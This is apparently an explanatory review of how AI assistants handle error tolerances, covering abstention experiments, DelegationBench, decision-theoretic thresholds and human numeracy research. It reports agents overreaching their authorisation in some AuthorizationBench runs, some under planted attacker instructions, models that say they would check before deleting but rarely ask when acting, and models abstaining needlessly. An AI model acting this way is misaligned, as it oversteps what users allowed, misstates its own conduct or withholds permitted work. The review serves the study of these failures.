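In the last stage of the experiment, the models had to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give it only if the rating exceeded a stated threshold. They abstained more as the threshold rose. But Moon reports from the same work that at a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed a 10% threshold should have answered almost everything. GPT-4o was too cautious here, whereas the four models in the *Nature* test were too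 bold, so a user can't correct for the error by always asking for a bit more certainty than they need.

The instructions in this experiment also broke the decision into steps, which may have helped. Moon cites *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), which found that frontier models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and worked out the expected score in separate steps.

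*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents RiskEval, a test that varies the stated penalty for a wrong answer and checks whether the model abstains more as the penalty grows. The frontier models tested almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so extreme that the best policy was to abstain often, and their scores collapsed. This is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* test, in which abstention did rise. The models and questions may explain some of the difference, and so may the wording, since a single line had a large effect in Moon's experiments. In both tests, however, frontier models answered far too often at high stakes. RiskEval also supports the same remedy as Moon's experiment, since scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold afterwards to the model's stated confidence.

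### Training models to follow the number

If models don't follow a threshold when told to, developers could try to train them to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried the most direct way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, maths problems with a random threshold in each prompt, and used the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues as the reward. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, should have taught the model to abstain more at strict thresholds. Instead, the model learned to abstain more in general, almost regardless of the threshold. It abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where it should always have answered.

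The second method worked much better. The model was not told the threshold. It gave an answer and a probability p that the answer was right, and software applied the threshold afterwards. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, which is what a model would get on average over all possible thresholds. The average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27.

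Wu and colleagues measured how much being able to abstain improved a model's ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. On hard maths problems, their small model gained 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. The skill partly carried over to factual questions, which the training did not include. On those questions, the model's stated probabilities were about as accurate as those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

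Later experiments have had similar trouble with thresholds in the prompt. Terven and colleagues did 12 reinforcement learning runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, across four variants, and found no consistent gain at thresholds the model hadn't met in training. Their runs were short, so longer training might do better. The separate component they trained to judge the answers did help. According to Moon, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that a single model trained to adapt to a stated penalty responded only weakly, while models each trained for one penalty beat an external threshold at high penalties. A developer might therefore do better with a few fixed modes, each with its own trained model, than with a slider.

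Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer and when to abstain, at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. After training at four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both trained models answered more than 90% of questions at the 75% threshold. Users often ask for short replies, and few would suspect that doing so could stop the threshold from working.

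### From answering questions to taking actions

Besides its chance of being right, an agent with tools has to consider how bad a mistake would be and whether the user has authorised the action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on this, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini and Qwen. In each of the 156 scenarios, the model reads an instruction, some context and a proposed action, then chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. None of the scenarios includes a numerical tolerance.

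The core of the test is 48 matched pairs of scenarios, twelve for each of four features. The two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ only in that feature. In one pair, the user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it can be restored for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. A model that takes reversibility into account should go ahead less often when the deletion is permanent.

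| What changes within the pair | Change in how often the models act (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user no longer asked for this action | −78.3 to −100 |
| The action can't be undone | −16.7 to −63.3 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65.0 |
| Other people will see the result | −16.7 to +1.7 |

All ten models responded strongly to whether the user had asked for the action, but they differed widely in how they responded to stakes and reversibility. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more than any other model (in 73.4% of scenarios), yet raising the stakes never changed how often it acted. The estimates for stakes and reversibility are rough, because 13 of the 24 scenario pairs used to test them also changed something else. When those pairs are excluded, the effect of higher stakes falls from 41.7 points to 12.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rises to 100 for Claude Opus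 4.8. The human standard is also approximate, since it comes from three computer science students who often disagreed.

Pochampally then turned the 48 scenarios used in this follow-up into tasks. The models had to do these themselves with simulated tools, instead of judging a proposed action. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging, although it could always ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 4.2% of cases, down from 47.5%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6.7%, down from 40.0%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two set-ups differ in several ways, including that the tasks never mentioned permission. Still, an assistant's answer to "would you check with me before deleting this?" is weak evidence of whether it will check.

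The models did far better when a written policy determined whether to act or ask. Pochampally gave such policies to three of them (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). Their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six of their errors were needless questions. They also made the right decision at all 17 points adapted from a retail customer service test.

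A rule such as "ask before deleting anything permanently" is probably easier to follow than a percentage because the model can check it against the facts it has, without estimating its own reliability. But these cases were short and artificial, and rules can fail in real use, as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw did. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's test, the written policy that made GPT-4o far too cautious required it to work out whether something was missing, which leaves more room for judgement than a rule about a named action.

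Agents that act without such rules often exceed their authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests agents on AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of overreach. According to Pochampally's comparison of the two tests, agents overreached in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the set-up. They overreached more under ordinary pressure to finish a task than when an attacker had planted instructions in what they read. The test counts only overreach, so it doesn't measure how many needless questions a more careful agent would have asked.

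### What a typed percentage can do today

None of these experiments gave a percentage to an agent with tools, so the question-answering results are the best available guide to what happens when a user tells an assistant to be 99% sure before it sends anything. A small open model may become more hesitant, but it will probably behave much the same at 99% as at 50%. A leading commercial model is more likely to respond to the number by asking the user more often at 99% than at 90%, though RiskEval suggests that even this isn't certain. The user shouldn't expect only one wrong message in a hundred from either model. The models in the *Nature* test couldn't keep their errors below 10% when told to be 90% sure, and although newer models may do better, a 1% limit is ten times stricter.

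The same number is more useful as a setting in software that holds back any action whose estimated chance of success is too low. There, it reliably changes how much the assistant does alone. It delivers the promised error rate only if the developer calibrates the estimates on tasks like the user's and recalibrates them when those tasks change. A user who can only type instructions will usually get better results by naming the actions that need approval, such as sending a contract to a new address, than by naming a percentage.

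## What tolerance would a well-informed user choose?

To judge whether people choose an error tolerance well, we need a standard for a good choice. We can use decision theory to derive one from the burden of asking the user, c, and the harm caused by a wrong action, L.

Suppose the assistant has a probability p of being right. If it asks, the user loses c. If it acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p and the user then loses L, so the average loss is (1 − p) × L. Acting has the lower average loss when (1 − p) × L is less than c, which rearranges to p > 1 − c/L. The confidence threshold is therefore 1 − c/L, and the error tolerance for a single action is c/L.

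Researchers call this Chow's rule, after Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that, for a perfectly calibrated agent, every other threshold gives a higher average loss.

Suppose a question costs the user £0.50, which is about two minutes of their time at £15 an hour. With invented prices for three kinds of mistake, the rule gives a very different threshold for each.

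| Action | Cost of an error | Confidence threshold | Error tolerance | Questions worth asking to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | £2 | 75% | 25% | 4 |
| Purchase | £50 | 99% | 1% | 100 |
| Deleting a file | £5,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 10,000 |

A 25% tolerance makes sense here, even though it looks careless, because a stricter one would have the user answer more than £2 worth of questions for each £2 slip it prevented. The rule depends only on the ratio L/c, shown in the last column. A user who can't put a price on a wrong purchase may still know whether preventing one is worth answering ten questions or a hundred.

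*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, an assistant that read a user's Microsoft Outlook email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then chose the one of three options with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in the middle, and opened the calendar and filled in the details when it was high. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends this scheme to language-model agents and adds a fourth option, preparing a draft or suggestion that the user can reject.

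LookOut's users could enter either the values of the outcomes or the two thresholds. Horvitz points out that a threshold entered directly still implies values for the outcomes. If each question costs £0.50, someone who sets a 99% threshold for everything is treating a calendar mistake as a £50 loss.

A model's choices about when to ask also imply how much worse an error is than a question. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or pass it to a person. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass half its decisions to a person. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, which by Chow's rule implies that an error is about twice as bad as a question, and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which implies that it is 11 times as bad. For two other models the estimate exceeded 100%, which no weighting of errors against questions can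 justify.

### One number for three kinds of action

Suppose that in one month a perfectly calibrated assistant has to handle 100 calendar entries at 90% confidence, 20 purchases at 99.5% and 10 file deletions at 99.9%. The table gives the average cost of errors and questions under four policies.

| Confidence threshold | Calendar | Purchases | Deletions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for everything | £20 | £5 | £50 | £75 |
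| 99% for everything | £50 (asks) | £5 | £50 | £105 |
| 99.99% for everything | £50 (asks) | £10 (asks) | £5 (asks) | £65 |
| A separate threshold for each | £20 | £5 | £5 (asks) | £30 |

The 99% threshold is the most expensive policy in the table because it interrupts the user for 100 calendar entries and still lets every deletion through. No single threshold costs less than £65 in this month.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) reports a similar problem in a version of Twenty Questions. A language model had to identify animals, worth 1 point each, and diagnose diseases, worth 10 each. The best single confidence threshold scored 11.49. Another method estimated how much each answer would improve the final decision and asked only if that gain exceeded the penalty for asking. It scored 14.14. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across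 games, diagnosis, flight booking and shopping.

Even a yes-or-no prediction can need two error thresholds, one for each answer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They assigned losses of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. With these losses, a prediction of a safe day should go to the expert when its chance of error exceeds 1%, while the threshold for a prediction of a warm day is 33%.

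*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives a robot's thresholds from a table of losses that its operator fills in. Derner's table assigns a loss of 5 to carrying out an ambiguous instruction, 3 to an impossible one, 20 to an unsafe one, and 1 to asking a needless question. The robot should then be at least 83% sure that an instruction is clear rather than ambiguous, 67% sure that it's clear rather than impossible, and 95% sure that it's clear rather than unsafe. In text-only tests on household instructions, the method's average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches. Scoring with the same losses that set the thresholds favours the method, although one of the simpler approaches was a prompt designed to take losses into account.

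The cost of asking also varies. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention, so each question delays the answers to the others. They prove that no policy can be optimal if it ranks questions by looking at each task separately. If a question costs £2 because the user is in a meeting, the threshold for a purchase drops from 99% to 96%, and a calendar entry is no longer worth asking about at all. In practice, the assistant could often wait until the meeting ends, an option that Chow's rule leaves out.

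### A hundred actions in a row

An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each action right has about a 63% chance of making at least one error over 100 independent actions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To have a 99% chance of completing all 100 correctly, it needs about a 99.99% chance of getting each one right.

These figures alone don't justify a stricter threshold. If the assistant is 99% sure of each of 100 purchases, errors will cost the user £50 on average, and asking about every purchase would cost the same. As long as the total loss is just the sum of the individual losses, the best threshold for one purchase is also the best for a hundred.

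Repetition does matter when one mistake ruins everything that follows, because the cost of an error is then the value of the whole task. It also matters when the target applies to the whole task. If a user demands a 99% chance of completing a 100-action task without error, and the assistant asks whenever it is less than 99.99% sure of an action, the user is in effect pricing every error at £5,000.

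In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that agents' results on a set of mainly software and research tasks fit a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would take to do the task. If that holds, an agent can reach 99% reliability only on tasks about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. An agent that succeeds at half of ten-hour tasks would reach 99% on tasks of about nine minutes.

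Real errors aren't independent, though. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. Excluding chains that no model completed, success fell from 93% on single tasks to 74% on the longest chains. Overall, success on 20-task chains was 33 percentage points higher than multiplying the single-task rates would predict. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful baseline but describes a different pattern, in which runs either go well or go badly wrong.

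The derailments tend to start early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An early error can therefore do much more damage than a late one, which justifies a stricter threshold at the start of a task.

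### When the person who answers is wrong

So far we have assumed that the user always answers correctly. Suppose instead that the user answers wrongly at a rate h. The expected loss from asking is then c, plus h × L for the user's mistakes, while the expected loss from acting is L times the agent's chance of error. Asking is better only if the agent's chance of error exceeds c/L + h. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves a general version of this result for a model that can pass cases to a second model. The first model should pass a case on only when the second model's advantage in accuracy exceeds the cost of calling it.

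Suppose the assistant is 99.9% sure which of two project folders the user wants deleted, while the user only half remembers and would pick the wrong one once in 200 times. Acting costs £5 on average. Asking costs £25.50, of which £25 comes from the user's own mistakes. The assistant should therefore ask this user only when its confidence is below 99.49%. A 99.99% threshold would make it ask here, at about five times the average cost of acting. Allowing for the user's mistakes barely changes the calendar threshold, which falls from 75% to 74.5%. It matters most when errors are expensive, which is also when the case for asking a person seems strongest.

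Yu and colleagues tested a version of this on the river data. When a fixed set of days is sent to the expert, review improves accuracy only if the expert is right more often than the model on those days. They calculated the expert's break-even accuracy as 93%, and in their experiment it fell between 90% and 95%, so an expert who was right 90% of the time would have made the predictions worse.

The formula assumes that the user's answer replaces the agent's guess, which isn't how an approval request works. A careless "yes" lets the agent's mistake through but doesn't create a new one, so the question wastes time without making the action worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which people checking an agent's work missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no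 meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Probabilities and prices that nobody knows

Chow's rule needs an accurate probability, and the required accuracy grows with the stakes. If an agent overstates its confidence by five points, a 99% threshold lets through purchases that are only 94% likely to be right. Each of those purchases carries an expected loss of £3, when asking the user would have cost £0.50. For a 99.99% threshold, a developer would need about 30,000 similar actions without an error to show with 95% confidence that the agent errs less than once in 10,000. Few developers will have that record for deletions of irreplaceable files.

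When the probability of error is unknown, one option is to assume it is high. Yu and colleagues' software raises the estimated chance of error to at least 50% whenever a day's data look unlike the data it learned from. At ten other river stations this happened every day, so the expert reviewed everything. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only if the expert was always available and never wrong. A user may also reasonably dislike a gamble more when nobody knows the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

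The other input, the harm done by an error, may be just as hard to supply. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that this harm is difficult to compare with the burden of a question when the two come in different units, as when a question takes minutes and an error exposes a medical record. A user can instead cap the error rate and let the system handle as many cases as it can within the cap. They prove that the best policy still has the same form, a cut-off on the expected loss in each case. A cap therefore also implies a ratio between the harm of an error and the burden of a question, but the ratio is hard to see because it depends on the mix of cases. In the first section's example, a 90% threshold produced a 1.5% error rate. A user who asked for 1.5% might think this made one error equivalent to 67 questions, but the threshold implies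 ten.

Some losses can't sensibly be given a price, such as the loss of the only copy of a dead relative's letters, or harm to someone else who never agreed to the risk. As L grows, the threshold approaches 100%, and the agent ends up asking every time. Asking still leaves a risk if the user sometimes answers wrongly. A standing rule that the agent must never take the action removes that risk, and a backup can reduce the loss. If the user can restore a deleted file with £2 worth of effort, deletion needs a threshold of only 75%.

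### Two reasonable people, two tolerances

Two users who agree on every cost and probability may still want different thresholds, because they may care about more than the average outcome, which is all that expected utility measures. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two coin flips. In one, the player wins 10 or loses 1, and in the other, the player wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, whether the amounts measure money or value to the player, but few people would be indifferent between them.

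An example from the economist Maurice Allais shows that this attitude can't always be explained by how much people value money. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, choosing the riskier option means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. No consistent way of valuing the sums produces both preferences. People seem to value certainty itself, and an assistant that asks gives them something close to it for £0.50.

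Defenders of expected utility reply that its rules follow from basic principles of consistent choice, and that people who use it do better in the long run. The long-run argument suits an assistant that makes thousands of small purchases. It is less convincing for someone who could lose their only copy of a thesis, because later successes won't bring it back.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, which allows a rational person to give extra weight to worse outcomes. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the improvement from each successively better one. Each improvement is multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting an outcome at least that good and r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so a 50% chance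 of something better counts as only 25%.

If the assistant acts, the worst outcome is a loss of L, which it avoids with probability p. Acting is therefore worth −L + r(p) × L, and asking is worth −c, so the assistant should act when r(p) exceeds 1 − c/L. For the cautious user, this means p must exceed the square root of the threshold that Chow's rule gives.

| Action | Threshold under expected utility | Threshold for the cautious user |
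|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 75% | 86.6% |
| Purchase | 99% | 99.5% |
| Deleting a file | 99.99% | 99.995% |

Neither user is making a mistake. Having a considered attitude of this kind is different from misjudging how much a small probability matters, although both can lead to the same choice. A test of whether people choose well should therefore accept a range of tolerances for each action.

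That range is small compared with the differences between actions. The cautious user roughly halves the tolerance for each action, whereas the tolerance for a calendar entry is 2,500 times the tolerance for deleting a file. A sensible tolerance therefore depends mainly on how much harm an error would do and how much trouble it is to answer a question, and users may know these better than they know percentages. If a user tells the assistant that replacing a file would take two 40-hour weeks and answering a question takes two minutes, the assistant can work out a threshold of 99.96%.

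## Do ordinary people understand small error rates?

A user can say, without doing any mathematics, that replacing a file would take two weeks, but choosing "99.9% reliable" on a settings page takes numeracy. Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, here mainly probabilities and percentages. Researchers have tested it for decades, largely because doctors ask patients to weigh the risks of treatments. Some of the test questions closely resemble the choice a user makes when setting an agent's reliability.

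### The tests and the scores

In 1997 Schwartz and colleagues published a three-question numeracy test. In one question, people must convert a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a car in a sweepstake into the percentage of tickets that win. The answer, 0.1%, is also the error tolerance of an agent with a 99.9% reliability target. Lipkus and colleagues expanded the test to 11 questions in *General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples* (2001), adding items about disease, such as which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the biggest risk. They tested 463 well-educated adults in North Carolina, all aged 40 or over.

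Later surveys asked broader groups the same questions. *Statistical Numeracy for Health* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2013) describes a 2008 survey of about 1,000 adults in the United States and 1,000 in Germany, sampled to represent each country's population. *Health numeracy in Japan* (Okamoto, Kyutoku and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of 300 adults whose age, gender and education matched those of the Japanese population.

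| Question | Educated US adults | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is the biggest risk: 1%, 5% or 10%? | 84% right | 83% | 79% | 97% |
| Which is the biggest risk: 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000? | 78% | 75% | 72% | 95% |
| How many people out of 1,000 is 10%? | 78% | 83% | 89% | 91% |
| If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of a prize, how many win? | 60% | 58% | 68% | 82% |
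| What is double a risk of 1 in 100? | 87% | 57% | 55% | 90% |
| What is 1 in 1,000 as a percentage? | 21% | 24% | 46% | 73% |

About three-quarters of Americans and more than half of Germans couldn't convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage (0.1%). The educated Americans did no better, with 79% getting it wrong. Far more people could rank 1%, 5% and 10%, but 17% of Americans and 21% of Germans failed. Some of them probably misread the question or weren't paying attention, since only 11% of Germans failed to work out 10% of 1,000, which takes more arithmetic.

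Scores also varied widely with education within each country. Americans who hadn't finished high school got 40% of the nine questions in the 2008 survey right, compared with 83% for those with a college degree. The gap was smaller in Germany, where the same groups got 62% and 81% right.

The latest international figures come from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* puts 25% of adults at or below Level 1 in numeracy, 31% at Level 2 and 44% at Level 3 or above. People at Level 1 can handle common percentages if the problem is explicit and takes one or two steps. Working out how many errors to expect in a month at a 99.9% setting is probably a Level 2 or Level 3 task, because a person has to subtract 99.9 from 100, convert the result to a proportion and multiply by the number of actions, without being told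 the steps. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that the share of adults with low literacy or numeracy rose significantly over a decade in 11 of 27 countries, including the United States, although ageing and migration explain part of the rise.

People who do well on these basic questions can still struggle when they have to combine probabilities. Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Risk Literacy*, wrote the harder Berlin Numeracy Test because many students were getting nearly full marks on older tests. In a sample of 300 people in Berlin, mainly current and former university students, participants got 89% of the Lipkus questions right but only 41% of the four Berlin ones. In the hardest Berlin question, people had to work out the probability that a poisonous mushroom in a forest is red, given that 20% of the mushrooms are red, and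 that 20% of red mushrooms and 5% of the others are poisonous.

The answer is 50%, because the red ones are four times as risky but a quarter as common. Users of an assistant can face the same problem. Suppose the assistant marks 20% of its actions as "risky" and gets 20% of those and 5% of the rest wrong. A user who checks only the marked actions will miss half of the errors.

### Ways to misread a reliability setting

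In the second row of the table, about a quarter of Americans and Germans chose wrongly when comparing risks such as "1 in 1,000", where the largest number belongs to the smallest risk. People can also make mistakes when they compare counts without accounting for group sizes, an error known as denominator neglect. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*, a review, describes a study that tested national samples in both countries for this error in judgements of how well a treatment works. A user makes the same error by worrying more about 12 mistakes in 2,000 purchases than about 8 in 100 calendar entries, although the second error rate is about 13 times the first.

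People sometimes assume the wrong denominator when a percentage is given without one. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a doctor who warns that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. The doctor means that 30–50% of patients will have them, but some patients think it means 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Someone who reads "1% error" in an assistant's settings could likewise take it to mean 1% of users, of days or of actions.

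The "1 in X" format also distorts how people judge risks. People tend to judge "1 in 12" as more likely than "10 in 120", although the two are equal. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) concluded that this effect is real but smaller than the first experiments suggested. Savadori (2025) had people rate probabilities on a seven-point scale and found the effect in a pilot with 176 participants and again in experiments with 342, 140, 144 and 125. Savadori also tested whether it occurs because the single "1" makes people empathise with a victim or because some outcomes come to mind more easily, and neither explanation accounted for it. The format may affect decisions too, since Pighin (2023) reports that it changes what people say they would do. A company that describes its agent as wrong "1 time in 1,000" may therefore alarm users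 more than one that writes "10 times in 10,000".

Percentages close to 100 can also look almost identical when they aren't, as a 99% target allows ten times as many errors as a 99.9% target. The wording of a risk can affect how people judge it too. Okamoto and colleagues described the same surgical risk as a survival rate and as a death rate. People who scored above the median on numeracy rated the two about equally, while those who scored lower rated the survival version as riskier, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is only indirect evidence about 99% and 99.9%, and it doesn't suggest that stating success always makes a risk look smaller. Trevena and colleagues write that a change looks larger when it is stated in relative rather than absolute terms, especially when the starting risk is small. A seller would presumably describe the move from 99% to 99.9% as "90% fewer errors"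 rather than "0.9 percentage points fewer errors", though both are accurate.

Many people also miss how small risks add up. The prize question in the table tests the simplest case, in which 1,000 tickets with a 1% chance each produce about ten winners. The 42% of Americans and 32% of Germans who did not answer it correctly would not be able to say how many errors to expect from 1,000 actions at a 1% error rate. The chance of at least one error over many actions is harder to work out, so presumably even fewer people would get it right.

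Breaking a risk into parts can make it look smaller. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines a finding that people judge an outcome less likely once they have seen the probability of each way it could happen. One explanation is that a series of small numbers makes people think "unlikely". Another, which the paper tests, is that people misinterpret the numbers. In either case, an assistant that lists separate chances of choosing the wrong recipient, the wrong file and the wrong date could seem safer than one that states the total.

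### How much of the problem is presentation?

Someone who can't write 1 in 1,000 as a percentage may still understand what one mistake in a thousand means. Trevena and colleagues, a group of 14 specialists in communicating risk, suggest that people who have trouble with figures such as 0.1% may be struggling with the decimal point rather than the risk. Okamoto and colleagues' results fit this, since the two questions with decimals had the highest error rates in the Japanese test, at 27% and 31%. Even specialists make mistakes with decimals. A table of definitions in Trevena and colleagues' guide converts 30 in 10,000 to ".003%", when the correct figure is 0.3%.

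Better displays help people understand risks to some extent, and giving them numbers makes a large difference. In trials of decision aids for patients, people who received numerical estimates were 1.7 times as likely to judge the risks accurately as people who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). The gain was larger when the aids gave the chances in figures rather than words. This counts against purely verbal settings such as "Allow low-risk actions".

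The choice between numerical formats matters less for simple risks. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which nearly 3,000 US adults read about a drug's benefits and harms in one of five formats, including percentages, frequencies out of 1,000, and combinations of the two. They then answered 18 questions. Average scores were between 13 and 14, so the difference between any two formats was at most about one question. People got roughly a quarter of the answers wrong even though researchers had designed the tables to be clear.

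Format matters more when probabilities depend on one another, as in the mushroom question. Reviews favour natural frequencies for such questions, which means giving actual numbers of cases. Suppose 20 of 100 mushrooms are red, and four of those are poisonous. Four of the other 80 are also poisonous. Readers can then see without a formula that four of the eight poisonous mushrooms are red. An assistant could report its errors in the same way: "I marked 20 of 100 actions as risky and got four of those wrong. I also got four of the other 80 wrong."

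Trevena and colleagues recommend comparing separate risks using percentages, or frequencies with the same denominator, and advise against ever using "1 in X". They also note that people understand and remember small denominators, such as 100, better than large ones, such as 10,000. Small denominators don't suit an agent that rarely errs, because a 0.01% error rate is not a whole number out of 100.

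Pictures can help some users. An icon array might show 1,000 small squares with one coloured in, so the viewer sees the errors and the total together. In a US national sample, García-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer found that visual aids were most useful to people with low numeracy who were good at reading graphs. People who struggle with both numbers and graphs would presumably gain less. If a company lets users choose their own display, they may not choose the clearest one. *The Lure of Beauty*, a study of 160 Spanish students, found that they selected displays largely for attractiveness and not for ease of understanding.

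The format of an error rate can also affect how people judge it. In a small experiment, the psychologist Ellen Peters and colleagues asked people to rate a risk stated either as a percentage or as an equivalent frequency. Less numerate people gave it an average rating of 2.5 as a percentage and 3.9 as a frequency, while more numerate people gave it 3.7 and 3.8. If a company replaced "0.1%" with "1 in 1,000", its less numerate customers might well choose a stricter setting, and it would be hard to say which setting reflected their actual tolerance for error.

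### Does numeracy lead to better decisions?

Experiments by Peters and Okamoto show that more numerate people are less easily swayed by wording. They also understand everyday risks better. Cokely and colleagues asked participants in Berlin about weather forecasts, medical treatments and claims for consumer products. Scores on the Berlin Numeracy Test predicted their answers better than intelligence, working memory or any other measure the researchers tried, and had twice the predictive power of older numeracy tests.

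These results concern understanding and consistency, which are necessary but not sufficient for choosing a tolerance well. Someone could understand 99.9% correctly and still require it for calendar entries, where it is far too strict. Most of the studies are correlational, so they can't show that teaching someone percentages would improve their settings.

Numeracy tests could still help a company decide what to show each user. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero found that people's ratings of their own number skills predicted their test scores well, so a short question about those skills during set-up might identify who needs more than a percentage. Their result may overstate how well this would work, because they followed up only the highest and lowest scorers, who are the easiest to tell apart.

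### Who would read 99.9% correctly?

To read the setting correctly, a user must know that 99.9% right means 0.1% wrong, and that 0.1% means one action in 1,000. None of the surveys tested exactly this, but two of their questions give a rough range. Finding 0.1% of 1,000 should be harder than finding 1% of 1,000, which 58% of Americans and 68% of Germans did correctly. It is probably easier than writing 1 in 1,000 as a percentage, which 24% of Americans and 46% of Germans did correctly. A reasonable guess is that about two in five Americans, somewhat more than half of Germans and three-quarters of Japanese would read the setting correctly.

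People who use AI agents may understand small error rates better than the general population. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a 2025 online survey, 70% of 771 parents got all four numeracy questions right. Even among users as numerate as these parents, a setting that shows only "99.9%" would mislead perhaps three in ten.

A better display would do the arithmetic for users. For an assistant that takes 50 actions a day, targets of 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% allow about 180, 18 and 2 wrong actions a year. Because these are all whole numbers of errors per year, users can see the tenfold differences without calculating anything. They only have to compare three numbers, much like ranking 1%, 5% and 10%, which about four in five Americans and Germans could do. On that estimate, the display would roughly double the share of Americans who read the setting correctly.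 It should also show how many questions the assistant would ask under each option, because users who see only the errors have no reason to choose anything but the strictest target.

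## How do people weigh small chances of error when they choose?

A user can know that 99.9% right means one wrong action in 1,000 and still give that one action too much or too little influence when choosing a setting. Psychologists call the influence of a probability on a choice its decision weight. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) point out that a decision weight is different from a belief. Researchers infer it from people's choices, and someone who can state the odds correctly may still choose as if the odds were different. A clearer display might therefore correct every misreading without changing anyone's choice.

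### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of decision weights. It describes how people actually choose, unlike Chow's rule, which is about how they should choose. The figures below come from the revised version in Tversky and Kahneman (1992), *Advances in Prospect Theory*. The researchers had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money, and worked out from these choices what each gamble was worth to each student.

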